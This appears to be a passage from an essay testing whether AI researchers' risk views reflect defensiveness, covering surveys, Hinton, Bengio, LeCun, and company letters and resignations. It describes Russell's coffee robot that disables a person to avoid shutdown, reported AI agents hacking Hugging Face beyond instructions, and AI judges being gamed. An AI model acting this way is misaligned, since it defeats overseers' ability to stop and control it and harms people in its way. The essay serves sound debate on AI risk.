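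The University College London survey doesn't help much here. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those they invited, and they offered no payment.

### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues take another way to think about insiders and outsiders from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built the guidance systems knew how many assumptions went into the test results, so they had some doubts. Officials who were committed to the missiles but hadn't built them heard the results without the assumptions, and were much more confident. Opponents of the missiles and people who favoured rival weapons were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts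 fairly high, falls into a dip called the *certainty trough*, and then climbs higher than where it started.

For AI, this predicts that researchers will be less sure of their systems than the executives who sell them, the investors who fund them and the enthusiasts who use them. It also predicts that members of the public who feel that others are imposing AI on them will trust it least. A simple version of the defensiveness hypothesis makes the same prediction about the public, but it predicts that researchers will be at least as confident as investors because their self-image depends more on the work.

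O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their survey can't really show this, because they compared researchers with the public, who are on the far side of the trough, and didn't survey executives, investors or enthusiasts. They did ask respondents how much of their job involves AI, so they could at least have compared people who build it with people who occasionally use it.

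The idea still helps interpret the 5%. People who are very unsure about the future will give some probability to nearly every outcome, whether or not it worries them. In the 2023 survey, 64% gave a chance above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A researcher who says 5% may just know from experience how often these systems surprise the people who build them, without having a particular disaster in mind or suppressing a fear of one.

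### What they think of other people's worries

Defensiveness is easiest to see in what researchers say about other people. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. A majority attributed the concerns largely to misunderstanding, with 44% saying to a large extent and 11% almost entirely. Another 17% thought misunderstanding played little or no part. Yet most respondents to the same survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more.

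These views are compatible, because many people do worry about conscious robots that hate us, and a researcher can think this is silly and still worry about something more realistic. But the gamers also thought less of the people who brought them bad news, and company and university researchers likewise differ in how they judge other people's worries. In the University College London survey, company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, though they weren't noticeably more complacent themselves. They were a little more likely than university researchers to name jobs (9% against 7%) or hype (7% against 4%) as their main worry, and complaining about hype would be odd if they wanted to make their industry look good.

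The first prediction mostly fails. Famous researchers and company researchers report about as much worry as other researchers. Only those who have spent longer in the field report slightly less, and the evidence for that is thin. The second prediction holds if we compare researchers with the general public, but not if we compare them with superforecasters, who are much better informed than the public. Researchers answered in private, so the surveys measure what they believe, not what they are willing to say under their own names. If they are protecting something, it seems to be the field's reputation with outsiders more than their own peace of mind.

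## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: three laureates, two conclusions

In the surveys, the most cited researchers worried about as much as everyone else, but percentages can't show how any one of them reached their view. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have all explained theirs in public. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind nearly all of today's AI. If that technology leads to a catastrophe, few people will have done more to cause it. Hinton and Bengio started warning in 2023 that it might, but *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes LeCun calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

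### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

In an August 2023 essay on why his colleagues resist the idea of catastrophe, Bengio also describes how he stopped resisting it himself. He began his research career in 1986, and for most of it he didn't think about how people might misuse his results, which seemed so far from human abilities. When he read an advance copy of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), he understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

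This is unusually direct testimony for the defensiveness hypothesis. A leading researcher met the argument, found no mistake in it, and says he avoided thinking about where it led. But he also says that at the time he believed human-level AI was a long way off, society would benefit greatly long before it arrived, and nobody could design safeguards for machines that would probably work quite differently from existing ones. Someone with those beliefs could accept Russell's argument and keep working without avoiding any of its implications.

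We can partly check Bengio's memory against what he wrote in 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a Facebook thread in which he moderated an argument between LeCun and Russell. He wrote that it wasn't clear people could solve the alignment problem, though it was reasonable to think they would. He didn't expect such machines in the near future, but thought it was not too early to start thinking about them. He also worried that somebody greedy for power might release a dangerous system even if experts knew how to build a safe one. He remembered his timeline correctly, but he was a little hard on himself about looking the other way. He discussed the danger in public and asked good questions about it, though he didn't apply it to his own work.

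When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him anyway. He still thought it lacked "system 2" abilities, the psychologist's term for slow, deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to build into neural networks for years. GPT-4 was visibly better at this, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a method of his own that might provide the reasoning abilities still missing. He concluded that human-level AI might be near, and gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

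Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this painful and thought about his grandson, who was 20 months old. On some days he wished he could dismiss the subject.

The pain is evidence that the argument threatened his professional identity, as the hypothesis requires, but not that this threat had kept him from believing the argument earlier. The threat to his identity also grew in early 2023, as the danger from AI came to seem closer and his own research more relevant to it. If defensiveness had mainly governed his opinion, he should have resisted harder then, but he changed his mind within months. Defensiveness may have delayed him until new evidence overcame it, or he may simply not have thought the problem urgent before. We can't tell which from his essay, because his feelings changed at the same time as his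 estimate of how soon the danger would arrive.

### Whether Bengio felt "lost"

Bengio disputes a BBC headline that some people cite as proof of his crisis, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* (31 May 2023). He says he never made that statement, to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he said it was emotionally challenging for people like him, who had built their careers and identities around bringing something useful to society.

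The BBC's article, however, directly quotes Bengio as saying "You could say I feel lost", and Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, repeated the words the same day. One of the two accounts must be wrong. Even the BBC's version is milder than its headline, because Bengio immediately adds that you have to keep going and encourage others to think with you. The sentence about career and identity is better evidence than the headline, since Bengio stands by it.

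### Hinton and the "normal excuse"

Hinton was 75 and had worked part-time at Google for a decade when he announced his departure in May 2023. According to CNN, he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had acted very responsibly. So he had felt that his job limited what he could say, but that March, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that computers might soon have ideas for improving themselves.

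Hinton gave several reasons for worrying. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, mentions fake images and text, lost jobs, and "bad actors" who would be hard to stop. His worry that machines might soon surpass people was newer. MIT Sloan reports that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He came to think they had an advantage, because identical copies of a model can learn different things and share them instantly. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. People have to pass on what they know by talking, and Bengio, who adopted the same argument, puts the rate of speech at about 39 bits a second.

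This technical argument is a reason to expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI, but it doesn't show that such a system would be dangerous. Hinton has mostly used analogies to address that question. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded when he received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he said he knew only one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and that it took a lot of evolution to bring that about. He compared training an AI system to bringing up a child, whom parents can reward and punish but mostly influence by example. But an engineer can change an AI system's internals directly, which a parent can't do with a child. LeCun relies heavily on this difference.

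Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton puts the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20%. In the Nobel interview, he called people crazy if they were sure either that AI would take over or that it wouldn't.

Hinton's most quoted remark is about guilt. "I console myself with the normal excuse," he told the New York Times, meaning that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Researchers made much the same claim in NeurIPS impact statements to play down the harm their papers might do. Hinton made it after accepting the danger, and he himself called it an excuse. Like the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos, he was protecting himself from blame, and he didn't need to deny that the technology was dangerous to do it.

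Hinton's account of his regret has shifted. In May 2023 the press reported that he regretted his life's work. In December 2024, CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quoted him as having no "guilty regret", the kind you feel when you knew at the time that you were doing wrong. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier. A year later he explained that he "wasn't very aware of the risks", as quoted by Sun (2025).

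A person can regret an outcome without feeling guilty about it. But Hinton's claim that he "wasn't very aware" of the risk understates what he knew. He signed the 2015 open letter, and he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about what is technically sweet. In a 2021 speech he told graduates in Mumbai that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". Self-image can apparently affect what a convert remembers as well as what a sceptic argues.

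Hinton's self-image might also have made it easier for him to warn people. He said in the Nobel interview that being an unbeliever at a Christian school had taught him to trust his own judgement, which helped when nearly everyone in computer science dismissed neural networks. He described himself as "very good at ignoring what other people say", and he may enjoy disagreeing with his profession. But LeCun worked on neural networks through the same years of neglect and now disagrees just as cheerfully with most of the industry about language models, so a taste for dissent is compatible with either conclusion about AI risk.

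### LeCun's case

LeCun doubts that language models will lead to anything intelligent enough to take over. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, yet robots still can't do household chores that a ten-year-old manages without training. He thinks this is because language models can't reliably work out cause and effect in the physical world. He wants to build "world models", which predict how their surroundings will change if they take a particular action. In January he said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was less sweeping, but he too considered current systems "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026).

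LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. In Seoul he said that AI improves bit by bit in many separate areas, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule humanity. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun thought developing AI with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft.

LeCun also claims that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that animals acquired a survival instinct through evolution, which machines never went through. Orangutans are clever, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling each other.

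Finally, LeCun thinks designers can control a machine's goals. His ideal system would use its world model to compare possible plans and choose the one that best met its objective. The objective would include safeguards against harming people, and part of it would be trainable, so that the system's handlers could teach it to behave. In his view, engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, whereas people can influence one another only from outside, through education and law. If a system still went wrong, a specialised AI could stop it.

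These claims support one another, because to cause a catastrophe a system would have to be extremely capable, have a bad objective, avoid correction and defeat whatever people sent against it. So LeCun can be wrong about language models and still be right that we will be safe. But the safeguards may not fail independently, because a careless company could easily get the objective, the corrections and the defences wrong at once.

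### The coffee robot

In the 2019 thread, Russell replied with a small mathematical example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, but the robot can prevent this by switching off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 2% chance that the person will switch off the robot. The robot can expect 0.98 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it switches the person off. It will switch the person off however small the chance of interference, although nobody gave it a fear of death or a desire for power.

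LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a robot without safeguards. Suppose the designers subtract *c* points for attacking anyone. The robot then scores 1 − *c* if it attacks and 0.98 if it doesn't, so it leaves people alone if *c* is more than 0.02.

Russell showed that a machine can have a reason to resist us without any instinct to dominate, which is a good answer to the point about orangutans. LeCun showed that a simple safeguard removes that reason in this example. But the robot had only one harmful option, so its designers knew what to penalise. The designers of a very capable system in the real world would have to anticipate every harmful option it might find. Russell thought they could never list all of these in advance, and proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

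LeCun didn't think anyone had to get the objective right the first time. He pointed out that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks when the bad effects became obvious. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in that, since people make mistakes and correct them. Bengio's reply seems better. He wrote that the more powerful a system is, the more harm each mistake does and the less warning there is before it becomes serious.

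Bengio also doubted that an AI police force would work. A neural network trained to satisfy another network that judges it tends to exploit the judge's biases. An AI that supervises other AIs needs the right objective too, so building one requires at least a partial solution to the problem it is supposed to solve.

LeCun's research could undermine one of his reassurances. In 2019 he told Russell that existing systems were trained in advance and then carried out their task without pursuing any objective, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that invents new strategies in the real world. This was a fair answer to worries about the systems of the day. But he has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop systems that plan actions with a world model, and such a system would be able to invent new strategies in the real world.

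### How far apart Bengio and LeCun are

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a simple way to locate this kind of disagreement. He asks for the probabilities of four statements, assuming no major change in regulation:

- *A*: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, somebody will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
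- *C*: if so, somebody's instructions will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is roughly *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if they are independent.

Someone who gives 50% to each of the first three and 80% to the last would put the risk at 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. Someone closer to LeCun might agree about how badly people will behave, but give superhuman AI only a 10% chance within ten years and the defences a 99% chance of working. That person would put the risk at 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.01, or 0.075%, a hundred times lower. These numbers are invented, but they show that ordinary disagreements about technology can lead two people to very different conclusions. They don't rule out defensiveness, since someone who wants to feel better about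 their work could easily move from 80% to 99%.

Bengio's FAQ also has a good answer to the point about household chores. An AI system doesn't have to match people at everything to be dangerous. One that was good with language but bad at physical tasks could still manipulate people, or pay them to do what it couldn't.

### Leaky sandboxes

In an October interview for Fortune, LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), slightly misreports him, because his "zero concerns" were about a recent series of incidents involving rogue AI agents. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) also makes this clear. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. LeCun said such incidents were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents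 were doing exactly what people had asked of them, in sandboxes (closed test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun is right that better engineering could have contained those agents, and that OpenAI was responsible for containing them. But his explanation hardly counts against Russell, whose complaint has always been that machines do what we ask in ways we don't want. It also weakens LeCun's case. In 2019 he expected designers to include safeguards because only stupid or incompetent people would leave them out, and Bengio warned him that "humans can easily do stupid things". In 2026 LeCun said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

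LeCun could reply that companies learn from accidents, as aircraft makers did after early jetliners lost their wings. He makes this comparison himself, and events haven't refuted it so far. But with this reply, his confidence depends less on designers being sensible and more on their mistakes staying small.

### His remarks about other people

LeCun's arguments do fairly well on the sorting questions. He denies particular steps of the risk argument, he answered Russell and Bengio at length, and he thinks language models are overrated as a route to both benefits and dangers. His comments about the people who disagree with him do less well.

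In the Fortune interview, LeCun called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded" and "crazy". He also called effective altruism "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI labs suffer from paranoia. Earlier, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, he said Amodei must be dishonest, morally corrupt or convinced of his own superiority, because he warned of doom while working on AGI. None of this bears on whether an AI system could escape control. People have also been rude to LeCun, who complained in the 2019 thread that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair.

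Some of his remarks, whether or not they are true, protect the industry more openly. He told Fortune that talk of AI killing everyone frightens the public, is bad for the AI business, and is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This seems inconsistent with his advice in May, reported in Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026), not to listen to chief executives because of their "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. But that advice was about forecasts of job losses, which may attract customers in a way that predictions of extinction do not.

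LeCun has a financial interest too. AMI Labs, which he founded, has staked $1.03 billion on world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and that investment will look much better if language models are a dead end. But he was already dismissing the danger in 2019, long before he founded the company, so his opinion can't have come from the money, though the money may make it harder to give up.

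### What three people can show

If a large stake in deep learning were enough to make someone deny the danger, all three laureates would deny it. Hinton and Bengio don't, so the simplest version of the defensiveness hypothesis is wrong. The three cases are still consistent with a weaker version, in which a threat to identity only makes people less likely to accept the danger.

Suppose that half of such eminent researchers would come to worry if identity threat had no effect, but only 30% would with the effect. The chance that exactly two out of three worry is then 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 37.5% without the effect and 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% with it. So even if the effect were that large, the result would be only about twice as likely without it. The evidence against the effect should be weaker still because Hinton and Bengio didn't change their minds independently. Bengio credits one of Hinton's talks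 with part of his reasoning.

The three also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show what caused the split. Bengio spent his career mainly at a university, Hinton was at the end of his, and LeCun worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, for about twelve years before starting a company. Their views on when human-level AI will arrive might alone explain the split. Hinton and Bengio were both calm while they thought it was far away, and LeCun, who still doesn't expect it soon, is calm now. Those views depend partly on what each man was working on. Bengio thought the gap between current and human-level AI might close quickly, partly because his own method might close it, whereas LeCun thinks the popular method has failed and his own is needed. Each of these two forecasts makes the forecaster's own research important, and this kind of pride made Bengio more worried and LeCun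 less.

Hinton's and Bengio's memories are also unreliable guides to why they changed their minds. In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. Within about two months he told the New York Times that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Bengio gives his old estimate as "decades to centuries" in his essay and 20 to 100 years in his FAQ. These differences are small and give no reason to suspect either man of dishonesty, but if they can't quite remember their old estimates, they are unlikely to remember exactly why they abandoned them.

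They also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. The most respectable reason a scientist can give is that the evidence changed. Bengio's admission that he looked the other way is less flattering and therefore somewhat more credible, though he may also be saying what he thinks his unconvinced colleagues need to hear.

The most useful evidence is what Bengio and Hinton said before they had a change of mind to explain. In the 2019 thread and the Mumbai speech, they both discussed the possibility of machines escaping control and put it well into the future. They moved it much closer within months of seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, as you would expect if they were relying on technical judgement. LeCun concluded that the same systems would never become intelligent in the way people are, so his calm is also consistent with his technical views. Even the three of them probably don't know whether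 they would have taken the danger seriously sooner if it had come from somebody else's invention.

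## Company researchers who call their own work dangerous

Since 2023, many people at the leading AI companies have acknowledged that their own work is dangerous. A simple form of the defensiveness hypothesis predicts that they would deny the danger more than anyone else, because they build the strongest systems and many of them own shares whose value depends on those systems. They have more to lose by admitting the danger than Hinton, who waited until he had left Google to speak freely about it. LeCun has never accepted it.

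### From one sentence to a resignation

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The Decoder reported that LeCun and Meta were missing from the signatories.

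The organisers thought people found it hard to voice such worries, and wanted to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion", according to Time. The statement's brevity helped, because signatories didn't have to say how likely extinction was or promise to do anything about it. A chief executive could sign it and continue training models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed a call for a pause that March, didn't sign this statement. He asked people who really believed in the risk, "why are you working on this at all?"

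A year later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote a more specific statement, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They listed dangers from deeper inequality to human extinction. They said that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from warning outsiders. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, to allow open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all withheld their names.

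Far more people signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made on the day the letter appeared (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Fewer than a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

Employees of frontier AI labs warned in an open letter that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the field down. They did not mention extinction or ask anybody to slow down yet. Nate Soares of MIRI called this "softpedaling" in comments reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Soares pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge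 had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it for the extra signatures.

Mowshowitz also cites Andrew Trask's rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by that evening. The employee totals came from LinkedIn and include recruiters and salespeople, and the letter was a day old, so these figures don't show what the other employees think.

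Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained models at Anthropic, was among the signatories. On 8 September he resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that his colleagues in the industry sincerely thought AI might "kill us all" before the decade ended.

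Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in his experience more senior employees are more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three.

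Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's figure of at least 10% within ten years with the 10% that researchers gave AI Impacts for losing control of AI. The comparison makes Hubinger sound more typical than he is, because the AI Impacts question had no deadline. When AI Impacts asked about the next hundred years, the median was 5%.

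### How people reacted

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert thought it spread so far because AI had already alarmed people that year. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground.

Other insiders agreed with Coxon, though not all in the same terms. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what odds he would give literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. But Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, called such warnings nonsense, according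 to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus first defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic, called him a junior employee or portrayed him as a Democratic operative. Marcus accepted that Coxon was in a position to describe what his colleagues believed, and saw good reason to think many of them did hold the beliefs he described.

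Marcus then argued that they were wrong. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he said, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human being, and he had never seen a convincing explanation. He also thought that people who train models have no special knowledge of how wars work.

Marcus is right to separate what Coxon witnessed from what he predicted. A researcher inside a company has good evidence about how fast its models are improving, but much less about whether scattered human populations could survive a conflict with machines. Marcus disputes one step in the argument for extinction, but his objection is weaker against the wider argument for catastrophic risk, because people could permanently lose control of their future without all dying. For example, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected that superintelligence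 built without better alignment would escape human control for good, and that "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

### Taking them at their word

The simplest explanation for what these researchers say is that they have considered the argument for AI risk and believe it. Some of them have spoken against their own interests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of recklessness too. Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for its most dangerous product while the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

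Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. If their fear were mostly for show, we would expect them to sound more alarmed in public. We have only his word for this, but Axios reporters who had talked to dozens of people inside the companies also found them "increasingly spooked". When AI Impacts asked in confidence, company researchers gave the same median probability of extinction as academics.

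The July letter is weaker evidence of belief than the number of signatures suggests. The seventy signatories who left public comments disagree widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building things smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the pace of progress was dangerous yet and just wanted a way to slow down later. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

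People can also sincerely come to hold a belief because those around them do. Someone who joins a company where colleagues routinely discuss how likely they think human extinction is may absorb an estimate from them before working one out, much as new weapons designers at Livermore absorbed the idea that their bombs would never be used.

Most of these researchers stay in their jobs, which is the hardest fact for this explanation to account for. Believing that your industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade is not a reason to help it. You need some further reason, and people usually say that somebody worse would do the work instead.

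### The careful builder

Perhaps the professional identity of these researchers has changed. If they thought of AI as a harmless tool, they would have to defend it against people who call it dangerous. But they may now see themselves as careful builders who can be trusted to make a dangerous thing properly. They would then have no need to deny the danger, because it makes their work more necessary.

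A claim that her company is reckless would threaten a researcher who sees herself as careful. So if this explanation is right, company researchers should accept warnings about AI much more readily than criticism of their employers.

The letters fit this fairly well. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, which accused AI companies of avoiding oversight. More than a thousand signed the 2026 letter, which blamed "intense competitive pressure", and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signing rate was also highest at Anthropic, which, as Nolan says, has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. But there are more ordinary reasons for the difference in numbers. People can lose their jobs for criticising their employers, and AI became much more capable between the two letters.

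In a single post replying to Coxon, Hubinger accepted that the product might kill everyone and still defended the people making it. He was answering Coxon's claim about what AI builders believe, not the one about irresponsible companies, and he added that he thought Anthropic was "trying its best".

Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, replied to the post in which Coxon called both companies irresponsible and wrote that this was "a common sentiment amongst my peers" (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). In the comments on the July letter, Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. If researchers were protecting their self-image as careful builders, they should have been the first to attack Coxon, but the attacks Marcus describes seem to have come from outside, apparently from the political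 right. However, colleagues who resented Coxon may have kept quiet.

Nobody has measured whether these researchers see themselves as careful builders, or shown that this self-image came before their belief that AI is dangerous. People who already think AI is dangerous are likely to choose an employer that promises to be careful. They would then talk exactly like careful builders, but their self-image would result from their belief.

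### Flattery and distraction

Critics attribute such warnings to self-interest, since a product that could end the world must also be enormously powerful. Axios reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Both companies were preparing to go public. Marcus thinks the past decade of such talk has made them richer, because investors put in billions more whenever somebody says that AI will kill us all.

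This claim is mostly about effects, and Marcus offers little evidence even for those. AI systems were improving rapidly over the same period, which would have attracted investors anyway. If the claim is also meant to explain motive, it has to account for why employees would be more frightened in private than in public. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear wasn't "galaxy brained marketing". That is easy to say, but odd to say before a share sale. Huang's position is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because he sells the chips and should be glad to encourage talk of extinction if it reliably brought money into AI.

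Even researchers who aren't trying to sell anything may find it flattering to think their work is dangerous. Working on the most important and dangerous technology in history is more exciting than working on software that summarises meetings. This could make them a little too ready to believe in the danger. Pride in doing good could have the opposite effect on other researchers.

The charge of distraction doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender responded to the one-sentence statement by tweeting that we should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", as quoted by Fortune (2023). The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism in her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, reports her warning that researchers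 were too preoccupied with AGI, which has no agreed definition and might never be possible. When an audience member complained that everybody already knew about the immediate risks she had raised, such as chatbot addiction, she answered that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

At the same conference, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic heard Bengio warn that people might one day use powerful AI to influence public opinion. Reisner's criticism that Bengio didn't mention that fake videos already do this is fair, and the omission shows how attention can drift from a current problem to a larger, hypothetical version of it.

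A few days of listening at a conference can't show whether talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms. Reisner himself thought that many developers were working on tangible problems and that the problem lay mainly in the public conversation. Few of the AI researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their main worry. Some comments on the July letter raised both kinds of harm. One signatory at Meta listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside losing control of AI, and one at Anthropic mentioned jobs and the environment.

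### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. At Anthropic they understood it well, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to Calcalist. Marks similarly wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

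1. If we don't build very powerful AI, somebody else soon will.
2. That somebody would be less careful than us.
3. Our being careful would make a catastrophe much less likely.
4. We don't add more danger by joining the race than we remove by being careful.
5. We have no better way to reduce the danger.
6. So we should build it.

Hinton's "normal excuse" uses only the first premise, to claim that he made no difference. The argument here is that the careful company makes things better, which needs a lot more proof.

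The first premise holds for each company alone but not for all of them together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all stopped. Each company is part of the reason that the others can't stop. So the premise describes one company's position fairly, but it is a poor excuse for leaving it that way. The July letter also makes sense coming from people who keep building, because they were asking for tools that would make the premise false.

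The second premise can't be true of everyone who believes it, since at most one company is the most careful. If the second most careful company left the race, its staff and customers might go to a more careful one. Most people also think they are more responsible than their rivals, so there is good reason to want an outsider's opinion.

Hubinger's admission casts doubt on the third premise. If nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, a careful company might fail in the same way as a careless one. Care would still help if it led the company to notice the danger in time and stop, but then the argument depends on the company being willing to stop.

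The fourth premise is easier to judge with some invented numbers. Say that a catastrophe has a 20% chance if a careless company builds superintelligence first and a 10% chance if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race, it has a 40% chance of winning. Then the total risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%,

which is better than the 20% we would face if it stayed out. But another strong competitor gives everyone a reason to hurry. If hurrying makes each company's work half as dangerous again, the risk becomes

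0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%,

and the careful company has made things worse. In this example the argument fails once joining the race raises everyone's risk by more than a quarter. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a company that wants to join can easily find some that justify it.

People most often skip the last premise. A company with money and famous scientists could campaign for binding limits, study how to verify them, or do safety research without training the strongest models. It might reply that politicians would listen less to a company that had fallen behind, and that some safety research needs the strongest models. These may be good replies, but the company ought to defend them.

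### What a sincere company would do

The argument is a reason if a company would behave differently when one of the premises turned out to be false. It is a rationalisation if the company would carry on regardless and find another premise. Since every company uses the same words, we have to look at what it does:

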